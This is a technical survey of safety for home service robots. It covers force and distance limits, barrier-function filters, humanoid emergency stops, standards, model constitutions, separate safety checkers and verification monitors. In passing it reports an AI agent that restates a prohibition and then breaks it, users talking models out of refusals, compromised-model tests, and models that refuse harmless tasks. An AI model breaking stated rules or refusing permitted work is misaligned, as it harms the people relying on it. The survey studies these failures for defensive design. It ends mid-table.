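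Researchers disagree about where the values came from. Zanella and colleagues trace them to older recommendations from Germany's accident insurers and to the University of Mainz, where researchers measured the onset of pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) says instead that the limits come from a literature survey and that nobody has ever verified them on human subjects. The specification's bibliography lists both the Mainz study and the insurers' recommendations, so the values may come from more than one source.

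In newer tests, the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF hit and pinched over 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure gauge. Behrens and Zimmermann intend their results to describe people of working age, who are the most likely to work beside a robot, so the tests do not settle the matter for the grandmother. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain began below the specification's limits, but the most people could bear was above them. The doubling of the limits for brief blows has better support, since *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also reports a threshold for impact roughly twice that for pinching.

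In healthy adults, pain is a cautious proxy for injury because it usually starts at forces well below those that injure. In people with brittle bones, the gap between pain and injury may be much smaller. Halving the force for a frail person is therefore a guess at a sensible margin, and none of these studies shows that half is enough. A maker who uses it should say it is a guess and test the actual robot's padding and speed on a measuring device.

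### Keeping a distance

A robot moving at 0.27 m/s needs about 15 seconds to cross a four-metre room. It would be more useful if it could move faster when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes controllers that switch between a contact limit and a separation function as people come and go.

The separation function needs a number too. ISO defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person. It has to be long enough for the robot to come to rest before they meet. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards her at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. The distance is then the sum of four terms:

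- The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m.
- The robot continues at full speed while it reacts: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m.
- The robot covers some ground while it brakes. If it slows down evenly, its average speed is half the original: ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 m.
- Margins allow for errors in the measured positions and for a hand that reaches out ahead of the body: 0.2 m.

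In symbols, with *v_h* and *v_r* for the speeds of human and robot, *T_r* and *T_s* for reaction and stopping time, and *C* for the margins:

**S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_s + C**

The total distance is about 0.97 m. Two-thirds of it comes from the person's walking, so slowing the robot reduces it only a little unless the robot also stops sooner. The 1.6 m/s walking speed is a convention from ISO 13855 and may not suit elderly people or children. A child running at 3 m/s raises the distance to 1.53 m.

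A small kitchen doesn't have this much room. Suppose the free floor measures 1.4 by 2.5 metres, and the robot and the grandmother are each half a metre wide. When they are at opposite ends, they are about 1.5 metres apart and the robot can work. When the robot moves to the middle, she can't stand 0.97 metres away from it anywhere on the floor, so it has to stop whenever she is in the room. The rule would also prevent it from ever handing her anything.

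In practice, a robot should slow down near people and stop only when necessary. *Safe physical HRI* did this with a robot arm, which slowed from full speed to 0.42 m/s when somebody came within 0.73 m. That was below the 0.50 m/s that the contact formula permitted for a blow to the chest. A kitchen robot would spend most of its day at the slower speed. It would also need a safety-rated way to detect people, which is harder in a home than in a factory. A laser scanner near the floor detects ankles but misses a hand reaching across the worktop.

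### Correcting a command instead of stopping

A small change of course is often enough, so the robot doesn't need to stop. It can calculate that change using a control barrier function, a formula *h(x)* that measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit. Here *x* stands for the current positions of the robot and whatever it must avoid. If the gripper has to stay 10 cm away from the grandmother's hand, *h* is the distance between them minus 10 cm. The safe set is all the states in which *h* is zero or more.

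To keep the robot in the safe set, a filter permits only commands that satisfy this condition:

**rate of change of h ≥ −αh**

Here α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The value of *h* may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly near zero, and not at all at zero. With α at 10 per second, a gripper 5 cm outside the boundary may approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and one 1 cm outside at up to 0.1 m/s. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays in it, provided it moves as commanded and *h* is correct.

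Of the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the VLA's command by minimising the squared difference between the two. If the VLA's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the VLA commands the gripper to move straight at her hand at 0.3 m/s from 1 cm outside the boundary, the filter cuts the speed to 0.1 m/s. The filter keeps any sideways motion, so the gripper can still move past her hand.

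In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add such a filter, called AEGIS, to an existing VLA, π0.5, without retraining it. A vision-language model first identifies the object most likely to get in the way. A detector then finds that object in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position in space. The software encloses the object and the robot's gripper in an ellipsoid each, and *h* is the gap between the two ellipsoids.

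They tested it in 1,600 simulated episodes with everyday objects as obstacles. When the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. When it could also rotate the gripper, the share rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. The robot also finished more of its tasks (up from 57.8% to 67.5% with rotation), partly because it no longer knocked obstacles into its own path. Each correction took 0.356 milliseconds, so computation time was not a problem.

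Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the software has found the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. In the tests, collisions occurred in between a fifth and a third of the episodes. The vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector put it in the wrong place. The software also discards the farthest 20% of the depth points as probable noise, and some of those may belong to the obstacle. Other collisions involved the rest of the arm, which the filter did not guard.

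*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the protection to the wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle as it moves. Averaged over six simulated conditions, collisions fell from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%. A real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

These obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, and the filter updated their position four times a second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 40 cm between updates. When no command satisfies all the conditions, Agarwal's software carries out the VLA's original command, which is about the worst thing it could do near a person. A robot in a home should stop instead.

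Both filters are therefore best used above the safety-rated functions, where they can make emergencies rarer. Their mathematics is sound, and an engineer could use it in a safety controller if the distance came from a safety-rated sensor instead of a learned vision model.

### When stopping is the dangerous part

If an arm on a fixed base loses power, its brakes engage and it stays where it is. A robot on wide-set wheels does much the same. A two-legged robot keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if the safety controller cuts the power.

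A fall involves far more energy than the contact limits allow. In the healthy adult example, the formula allows the robot to transfer *F*²/2*k*, or about 1.6 joules, to the person's chest. A 30 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.7 m releases about 206 joules, roughly 130 times as much. Not all of that energy would reach somebody underneath, but the contact limit doesn't protect them from a fall. A robot 1.6 m tall can also fall on anyone within about 1.6 m of its feet, well beyond the 0.97 m in the kitchen example.

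A humanoid's emergency stop therefore has to be a movement. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a fallback controller brings the robot to a stable stance, with both feet on the ground and the arms raised beside the body. Whether this works depends on what the robot is doing when the stop begins, so Sun and colleagues trained a monitor to estimate, moment by moment, the probability that a stop would succeed if it started now. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid picking up an object and carrying it to another place, copied the recorded states into a simulator, and ran the stop from each one. The simulator labelled a state unsafe if the robot fell or hit anything. They then ran more simulations, concentrating on the kinds of state that the monitor got wrong.

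The monitor can evaluate a stop that somebody has ordered, and it can also start one itself if the estimate drops too low, before the robot reaches a state from which it cannot stop safely.

In five new runs on the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states, but it would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of the safe ones. When the researchers raised the floor friction in simulation, recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The feet no longer slid a little during the sudden stop, so the robot tipped over them. This problem could occur every day in a flat with both tiles and carpet.

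In most of the failed stops in the simulated tests, the robot stayed upright. Its legs typically stood still while its upper body hit something on the way to the final pose. If somebody triggers a stop just as the robot hands the grandmother her tea, its arms will move up beside its body while her hands are next to them, and the cup may still be in the gripper.

Sun and colleagues' claim that the monitor can satisfy SIL 2 is unconvincing. They base it on the monitor recognising over 99% of unsafe states at a strict setting, but that figure comes from simulation, where the same setting misjudged 38% of the safe states. More importantly, SIL 2 limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which accuracy on a test set doesn't measure. If a robot got into an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor missed 1% of them, it would miss one every 100 hours on average, whereas SIL 2 allows at most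 one dangerous failure per million hours.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lets a humanoid robot fall on purpose when it cannot stop upright. Two learned estimators predict whether the robot can still stop on its feet. Unless both have predicted that it can over the last few readings, the controller switches the joints to damping, which resists movement and makes the fall less violent. In 179,650 simulated stops that began from recorded human movements, the robot stopped upright 96.4% of the time. The success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the point of no return for an upright stop was around 2 to 3 m/s, much faster than a service robot should move while carrying a drink.

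The stopping controller uses only the robot's posture and motion, with no map of its surroundings, so it cannot steer a fall away from the grandmother. Long and colleagues leave the design of a better fall to others. Until someone solves this, a maker can avoid most of the problem by using a wheeled base where there are no stairs, or by having the robot sit down before it works close to a person. Sitting also helps if the battery fails, because no controller works without power.

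### The state of the standards

The second edition of ISO 13482 was still awaiting approval in mid-June 2026, at stage 50.00 on ISO's scale, and the 2014 edition stays in force until the new one replaces it. The 2024 draft excludes vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, the most common home robots, which have their own standards. It covers mobile robots that fetch and carry, and the hazards it addresses include instability during travel, instability after a collision, and loss of power.

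A standard for robots that need power to stay upright is further off. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft that month, at stage 30.20. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put completion in mid-2028. The standard will apply only in workplaces that the public cannot freely enter. It excludes household robots and refers their makers to standards such as ISO 13482.

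ISO is also preparing common requirements for industrial and service robots, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements*, but these were still a working draft in April 2026. In the meantime, anyone who sells a two-legged robot for the home has to decide what it should do when it can't stay upright or stop, and show that this behaviour is safe for anyone next to it.

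## Enforcing rules that depend on understanding the situation

A service robot can obey every limit on force, speed and distance and still put a metal cup in the microwave, pour soap into a mug that someone will drink from, or give a grandmother another person's pill. To prevent these harms, some part of the robot has to work out what the objects are, what people will do with them and what will probably happen next.

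Engineers have tried four methods: simulating the robot's actions in advance, giving its model written rules, having a separate checker review commands before they reach the motors, and marking dangerous regions. Their judgments take from a sixth of a second to almost half a minute.

### Simulating each action before taking it

A consequence engine is a simulator that tries out the robot's possible next actions and scores the results before the robot moves. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains it with the example of a robot and a person near a hole. The engine rates each action's danger to the robot and to the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.

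| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right and bumps into her on purpose. Under an absolute rule against touching people, the robot would have let her fall.

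Winfield and colleagues tested this with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second e-puck stood in for the person and drove towards the hole, which it could not sense. The engine ran on a laptop every half second, using the robots' positions from an external tracking system. Its simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so each run could cover 300 simulated seconds, enough to follow 30 actions for 10 seconds each.

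When one robot was in danger, the rescuer always deflected it from the hole by getting in its way. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. It saved neither in the other 14 runs, according to a New Scientist count that Gizmodo quotes.

In one of the failed runs that Winfield and colleagues describe, the rescuer tried to reach both robots at once and was too late for either. The engine started afresh every half second and had no way to favour one of two equally endangered robots. Rescues succeeded when small chance differences in starting position or timing made the engine detect one danger first. The 58% therefore depends partly on how precisely the researchers lined up the robots. A rule that made the rescuer stick to its first choice would probably have saved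 one robot in most of the failed runs.

Later work made the engine's choices easier to check and moved it to bigger robots. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield verified the decision procedure in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). To do this, they replaced the scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and who suffered it, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains. Verification can show that the robot chooses correctly among the predicted outcomes, but the predictions can still be wrong. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes four experiments in which one humanoid robot kept another, again standing in for a person, from harm. This version of the engine simulated only a sample of the possible actions.

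In a home, people move much faster than these stand-ins. The e-puck "person" covered 70 cm in ten seconds, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 80 cm between two runs of the engine. The engine typically fails by missing harms that its simulator doesn't include. Winfield and colleagues programmed the surroundings in advance, so the robot could not respond to changes in them. To predict a scald, the simulator would need to include the tea, its temperature and the grandmother's shaking hands. On his blog, Winfield (2014) claims only that the robot is "minimally ethical", which seems fair.

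### Giving the model a constitution

A model that reads a constitution doesn't need such a simulator, because it can use its general knowledge. In AutoRT (2024), the forerunner of today's robot constitutions, a language model that controlled robots checked its own proposals against rules that Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues had written by hand.

Sermanet and colleagues had models write the rules instead. They began with pictures of everyday tasks in homes and offices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make a scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then wrote some instructions that would be harmless in the new scene and some that would be undesirable, along with rules against the undesirable ones. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

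This produces thousands of overlapping rules. A merging procedure keeps only those that the constitution doesn't already cover and that cause no ethical conflict. An amending procedure then prompts a language model to invent a situation in which a rule gives a bad result, and to amend the rule accordingly. It can repeat this many times. For example, Asimov's First Law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law therefore requires the robot to minimise harm. This change is sensible, but it turns an absolute rule into one that requires weighing harms.

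The ASIMOV Benchmark draws some of its questions from the hospital injury reports. A US monitoring system collects about 500,000 reports a year from the emergency departments of some 100 hospitals, and Sermanet and colleagues used 338,265 cases from 2023. They had Gemini turn the cases into short scenes with a proposed action. In one, a 68-year-old woman can't reach the top shelf of her closet, and the proposed action is to stand on the very edge of a chair. These questions test whether a model knows how people get hurt, but most don't involve a robot. The benchmark also has questions about edited pictures and about moral dilemmas. Its successors are ASIMOV-2.0 and ASIMOV-Agentic.

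People voted on whether instructions were undesirable, producing labels for 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set. A model's alignment rate is the share of these labels it matches. The top rate, 84.3%, is the average of two conditions. In the normal condition, the model reads the constitution and judges the instruction. In the adversarial condition, the researchers reversed the model's idea of good and bad to imitate a compromised model, but told it to follow the constitution strictly.

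| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles by the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

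The generated rules did better than the human-written ones mainly in the adversarial condition. In the normal condition, the three-word rule "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, only 1.4 points below the best constitution in the table. With 1,140 labels, chance can shift a score by about a point, so the difference is weak evidence that long constitutions help a model that already works properly. The model without a constitution was also asked a vaguer question (whether the instruction was undesirable, instead of whether it broke a rule), so its 83.6% isn't strictly comparable. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average score for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%, so amending rules does not always help.

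The best constitution has almost 298,000 characters, about as many as a short novel. The model takes time to process all of them along with the instruction, and few families would read a document that long. A version with 12,545 characters scored 82.3% and looks like a better choice.

Even in the normal condition, the model with the best constitution disagreed with people on about one in eight labelled instructions. The alignment rate doesn't show how many of these disagreements were missed hazards and how many were needless objections. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because a rule protected living things, though some people would agree with that objection.

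If a robot followed "never put hot drinks in her hands" only seven times out of eight, the family would not consider it a fixed rule. The error rate in a home may well be lower, because the benchmark contains many awkward cases and many questions about preferences instead of injuries. But the 84.3% doesn't measure how much lower, and a maker should not use it to justify presenting a constitution as a fixed harm rule.

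### A checker between the planner and the motors

A planner with a constitution may end up judging its own proposals. Engineers can instead put a separate checker between the planner and the motors, and let only approved actions through.

Xu and colleagues, whose coding agent restated a prohibition and then broke it, offer an explanation that supports this separation. The prohibition is near the start of the agent's instructions, and hundreds of steps of text and images accumulate after it before the arm reaches the obstacle. When the obstacle stood beside the target, the agent using GPT-6 Astra avoided it in 50.6% of runs without stored skills and 19.4% with them, because it replayed movements learned in scenes without obstacles. Across all tasks, the agent with skills avoided the obstacle less often with Astra (34.4%) than with GPT-5.5 (43.8%), an older and weaker model.

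The checker is an ordinary geometric program. The software draws a box around the obstacle, and the agent proposes a route as a series of points. The checker rejects the route if the gripper, or anything it holds, would come within 12 cm of the obstacle or pass less than 5 cm above it. The agent must then propose another route. With Astra, this check alone raised the avoidance rate from 34.4% to 80.0%. On a real arm with GPT-5.5, the complete system raised it from 45.0% to 82.5% over 40 runs.

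Most of this checking happens before the arm moves, when a delay does no harm. The checker misses dangers that aren't geometric. For example, it will approve carrying hot tea over a sleeping child as long as the route clears the box.

A checker needs its own model to recognise such dangers. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", a protected second model that checks every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They tried the checking step on seven driving situations in which the first model had already issued a dangerous command or answer. With the plainest prompt and no constitution, the second model judged five of the seven correctly. It judged all seven correctly with some constitutions, but also with a more careful prompt and no constitution, so a second look may matter more than the written rules. Seven cases are very few, and the full safety brain remains a proposal.

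Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, let the checker work out the detailed rules for itself. Their system, CORE, starts with a general instruction such as "follow pedestrian social norms". It then works in three steps:

- A vision-language model looks at the camera image and describes safe and unsafe regions using the words *on*, *near*, *around* and *between*. A wet-floor sign makes the area around it unsafe, and a row of traffic cones closes the space between them.
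- Other software finds these regions in the image and uses depth measurements to place them on a floor map with 20 cm squares. A square counts as safe if at least half of the observations there say so.
- A control barrier function corrects the robot's movement ten times a second to keep it in the safe squares.

In simulation, CORE prevented the violation in 28 of 30 runs that steered the robot towards a forbidden area. Plain obstacle avoidance prevented none, because it treats the gap between two cones as free floor. Rules that a language model wrote before seeing the place prevented five. On a real Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, half of them on safe tasks. Most of the failures occurred because the software missed an object or put a region in the wrong place, and none were caused by the barrier function itself.

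CORE's model takes 4.1 seconds for each judgment. Ravichandran and colleagues compared several models on 100 images:

| Model | Unsafe regions identified | Time per judgment | Distance a person walks meanwhile (1.6 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 2.2 s | 3.5 m |
| Gemma 3 27B (used in CORE) | 85% | 4.1 s | 6.6 m |
| Llava 34B | 56% | 6.0 s | 9.6 m |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 73% | 26.6 s | 42.6 m |

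The barrier function keeps running between judgments, but it uses the latest map, which may be out of date. CORE typically fails by producing the correct rule too late. In two of the 60 simulated runs, the model recognised a hazard only after the robot had gone wrong. Moving more slowly or looking further ahead can reduce this risk, but neither helps much when a boy runs in from the next room.

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that 90% of journeys will stay safe, provided that the model's measured detection rate holds. They are right to state a number, but a robot that crosses a flat 20 times a day could still make two unsafe journeys a day, which is far too many.

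### Turning hazards into regions of space

CORE marks the same places as off-limits to the robot itself, whatever it is carrying. But a robot carrying a cup of coffee needs a different map from one with an empty gripper. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, 2026) therefore show a vision-language model both the scene and the task.

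The model first decides whether to reject the task, as it should if asked to put a metal cup in a microwave. If it accepts the task, it lists pairs of objects that could be dangerous together and a position to avoid for each pair. For "move the cup of coffee next to the laptop", it returns the cup and the laptop as the pair, a spill as the hazard, and the space above the laptop as the position to avoid.

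The software then finds the laptop in the camera image, measures its position, and extends its shape upwards into a pillar. It fills this pillar with points and smooths them into a density ρ, which is high inside the pillar and falls off around it. A formula turns the density at any position *x* into a number that a controller can use:

**Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ**

Here ρ_ref is the density at the surface of the pillar, and κ sets how far the pillar's influence reaches. Γ is 1 at the surface, more than 1 outside and less than 1 inside. If κ is 2, Γ is 2.15 where the density is a tenth of ρ_ref and 0.65 where it is twice ρ_ref. The software calculates Γ at the corners and face centres of a box around the cup, since the rim could be above the laptop while the gripper is not. It takes the lowest value and steers the arm away as that value approaches 1.

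In simulation, the robot using the new method finished the task without entering a hazardous region in 81.4% of runs on average, compared with 51.7% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. But half of the tasks in this average contained no hazard. On the three tasks with a preventable hazard, the new method succeeded in 80.0%, 60.0% and 57.6% of runs, compared with 0%, 10% and 0% for ordinary avoidance. The new method still failed in about a third of these runs. It also lowered completion of one task, carrying a raw steak, from 100% to 75.8%.

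The method rejected all 96 runs of the dangerous tasks and none of the 183 acceptable runs. The 96 runs covered only three tasks, which were putting metal in a microwave, pouring soap into a drinking mug and putting a fork in a toaster. A model that saw only the written task also rejected all 96, but it rejected 105 of the acceptable runs too. Seeing the scene mainly prevented needless refusals.

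The model evaluates the scene only once, before the arm moves, so its delay doesn't slow the steering. But the map cannot change, so if somebody moves the laptop or reaches across the table, the robot keeps avoiding the region where the hazard used to be. The list of positions to avoid is also too short for many harms. It includes *above*, *below*, *inside* and *between*, but it can't express that tea is too hot or that a tablet belongs to someone else.

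Chen and Chandra (2026), in *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, give the model a simpler task, which it completes faster. The model processes the scene and outputs a single number for how cautious the robot should be. This number adjusts the constant α in a control barrier function, so that greater caution lowers the speed at which the robot may approach a boundary. The model takes 0.158 seconds on average to produce the number, while the controller runs every 0.0167 seconds without waiting for it.

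A limit based on distance and speed restricts how far the model can reduce the robot's caution. If the model gives a wrong answer, the robot may be too slow, or less cautious than it should be within that limit, but the limit still applies. The drawback is that a caution level carries very little information, so it may slow the robot near a child but can't specify that the robot should keep the tea away from the child.

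### What "fixed" means when a model reads the rule

A maker who calls a rule fixed may mean that nobody can change its text, but the family will assume that the robot treats the same situation the same way every time. These two meanings differ little in practice when the rule is a limit of 50 °C and the robot has a reliable thermometer. If a learned model interprets the rule, the robot's behaviour can change even though the text stays the same.

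A maker can't assume that a constitution tested with one model will work equally well with another. On the hospital-based questions, Sermanet and colleagues found that adding Asimov's familiar laws as a constitution raised GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with people from 90.61% to 92.03% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 89.74% to 87.60%. These changes are small, and some of them may be chance because there were only 163 human labels for these questions.

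The prompt around a rule also affects how well a model applies it. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped having their model write out its reasoning, the share of unsafe regions it identified fell from 85% to 77%, and the share of safe ones fell from 91% to 61%. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared an ordinary written prompt with a set of predefined functions for reporting hazards. The functions cut GPT-4o's needless refusals from 79.8% to zero but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's missed hazards from 0.7% to 23.6%. An engineer who improves the prompt for one model could therefore make the robot more dangerous with another.

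The camera image affects the verdict as well, as CORE's late recognitions show. Users have also talked systems of this kind out of refusals.

If the robot in the flat downloads a new model on Thursday night, it might on Friday hand the grandmother a drink that it would have kept from her on Thursday, even though nobody has changed the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the constitution with that of an official copy. This check would detect an altered text, but it would find no difference here.

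A maker who wants to call such a rule fixed should at least freeze the model, the prompts and the image processing along with the text, and treat a change to any of them as a change to the rule. After each change, the maker can run the new version on the same recorded scenes and have a person review every verdict that changed. This testing won't show how the robot will judge a scene it has never encountered.

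It also helps to let the model add restrictions but never relax the measured limits. In the flat, the model could stop the robot from serving tea at 45 °C if it flags a possible sleeping powder, but it could not approve tea at 70 °C. The model may still miss the powder, or stop the robot from bringing the grandmother her own evening tablets. The maker can reasonably call the temperature limit fixed, but should publish an error rate for the model's judgments and name the model and prompts that produced it.

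## Proving and testing compliance before release

Before selling a service robot, a maker needs evidence that the robot obeys its harm rules. The strongest claims usually cover the smallest part of the robot. A mathematical proof covers every possible case, but only in a simplified model of the robot's decisions. Tests can include the cameras and motors, but they cover only the cases somebody tried. Use in a real home tests the whole robot, but a maker needs an enormous number of hours without an injury to support even a modest claim.

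### Checking every case in a model

A model checker is a program that takes a simplified description of a system, works out every situation the system can get into, and looks for one that breaks a rule. Suppose the description of the tea robot records only whether the tea is hot or cool and whether the cup is on the table or in the grandmother's hands.

| Situation | What can happen next |
|---|---|
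| Hot tea on the table | The tea stays hot or cools |
| Cool tea on the table | The robot hands her the cup |
| Cool tea in her hands | She keeps the cup, puts it down, or gets a hot top-up from the robot |
| Hot tea in her hands | Forbidden |

The checker starts with hot tea on the table and follows every possible step from there. It soon finds a route to the forbidden situation: the tea cools, the robot hands it over, then the robot tops it up while she is holding it. This route is called a counterexample, and it shows the engineer which rule to change. Suppose the engineer now lets the robot top up the cup only while the cup is on the table. When the checker runs again, it reaches the first three situations but finds no step from any of them to the fourth. In the model, the robot therefore never reaches the forbidden situation, however long it runs.

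The proof holds only for the steps in the description. The engineer forgot that the grandmother can pick up a hot cup from the table herself. Adding that step makes the forbidden situation reachable again, and no change to the top-up rule can prevent it. The engineer has to restrict the harm rule to drinks that the robot hands over, or have the robot keep the cup out of her reach until it cools.

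For a duty, such as calling for help, the checker looks for a loop in which the robot stays busy but never makes the call. For example, a rule that sends the robot to its charger might outrank the call. If the battery reading is faulty, the robot could then drive to the charger, leave and turn back indefinitely.

Webster, Dixon, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to a real household assistant in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (2016). The robot, Care-O-bot, worked in the Robot House, a sensor-equipped home at the University of Hertfordshire. The researchers described its high-level planner and surroundings in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together, and translated the description for an existing model checker. This kind of check can prove what the robot will do once its software registers, for example, that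 the fridge door is open. The proof doesn't cover sensor faults, so the robot may still do nothing if the door sensor sticks. Webster and colleagues describe how simulation-based testing and user trials could complement the proof.

The tea model has the same gap. Suppose the engineer adds a thermometer reading that can differ from the real temperature, which brings the model to eight situations. The checker finds a counterexample in which the tea is hot, the thermometer reads cool and the robot hands over the cup. The engineer can prove only the weaker rule that the robot never hands over a drink it measures as hot, and somebody has to test the thermometer separately.

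Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of situations, so 30 facts give over a billion. Model checkers can avoid listing them one by one, but a VLA has no short list of rules to describe, and its inputs are whole camera images. Model checking suits the small, hand-written parts of a robot, such as the priority order of its rules or the logic that switches it into lifting mode.

### From a formula to a running verdict

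A runtime monitor watches one actual run, so its verdict can cover events that nobody put into a model. For the rule about freshly poured tea, a single flag was enough. Engineers can build monitors for other temporal formulas by working out, at each moment, what the formula still requires. "*p* until *q*" requires nothing more once *q* is true. If only *p* is true, the same "until" has to hold from the next moment on. If neither is true, the robot has broken it. For the tea rule, the monitor therefore has to remember which of these is the case:

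- No pour is waiting for a cool reading.
- A pour is waiting, so the cup must stay out of her hands.
- The robot has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can change that.

These are the states of a small program, which moves between them according to *poured*, *cool* and *in_hands*. After a pour, the verdict on it starts as "undecided". A cool reading changes it to "kept", and putting the hot cup in her hands changes it to "broken". The verdict on the whole rule can't be "kept" while the robot is still running, because the next pour could break it. To check the call for help, the program also counts seconds. After a fall, it returns "undecided" until the call goes out, when it returns "kept", or until 60 seconds pass without a call, when it returns "broken".

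In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built monitors of this kind for simulated robot arms. One rule requires a robot to hold an object stably until releasing it. After a violation, an ordinary monitor stays in the "broken" state, so it can't record whether the robot regained its grip or later dropped something else. Huang and colleagues therefore gave each monitor a second formula that describes recovery, and they restart the monitor when the robot recovers. They also divide the number of violations by the number of times the rule applied, so that a robot doesn't get credit for dropping nothing if it never picked anything up.

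A monitor can also check an action before the robot carries it out. Safety Chip, which Qin and colleagues list in their survey, checks proposed actions against temporal rules, blocks violations and prompts the model for another plan.

All of this depends on whether *in_hands* and *cool* are correct. Some monitors return a margin instead of a yes or no. *MANIGUARD* (2026) traces this distinction through earlier work. For a limit of 50 °C, the margin is 50 minus the reading, so 48 °C gives +2 and 70 °C gives −20. If the thermometer is accurate to 3 degrees, the monitor should treat any margin between −3 and +3 as undecided, and the robot should keep the cup.

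Camera errors are harder to handle. Suppose a vision model processes ten images a second and wrongly reports that the cup is in her hands in one image out of a thousand. The monitor would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds while hot tea is waiting. If the monitor required three wrong results in a row, and the errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about once in three years. But the errors are not independent, because steam on the lens can spoil every image for several seconds.

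A monitor that waits before reporting a violation can also miss short ones. Huang and colleagues use brief waiting periods where simulator noise requires them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long simulated robots exceeded their limits. On a set of tabletop tasks, the longest spell above the force limit in a violating run typically lasted one control step. A monitor that waited for a second step would have missed the violations in at least half of these runs.

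If a visitor blocks the camera's view of the cup for five seconds after a pour, the monitor should treat both "waiting" and "broken" as possible. Even if the cup is on the table when it reappears, the grandmother may have held it in the meantime, so the verdict on that pour stays undecided. A maker should publish the number of undecided verdicts and not count them as cases where the robot kept the rule. Huang and colleagues' monitors avoid these problems by reading positions and contacts directly from the simulator. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who uses such monitors on a real robot must measure how much less reliable they become.

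### Tests of judgment and tests of action

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models or robots. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses ASIMOV-2.0 to test models' judgment with questions about texts, pictures and generated videos. ASIMOV-Agentic, announced in July 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), tests the judgment of a model that supervises a robot. SafeManip and SafeVLA-Bench score robots' movements. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot will use a familiar movement where it would cause harm.

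| Benchmark | What counts as a violation | Scores | Did a real robot move? |
|---|---|---|---|
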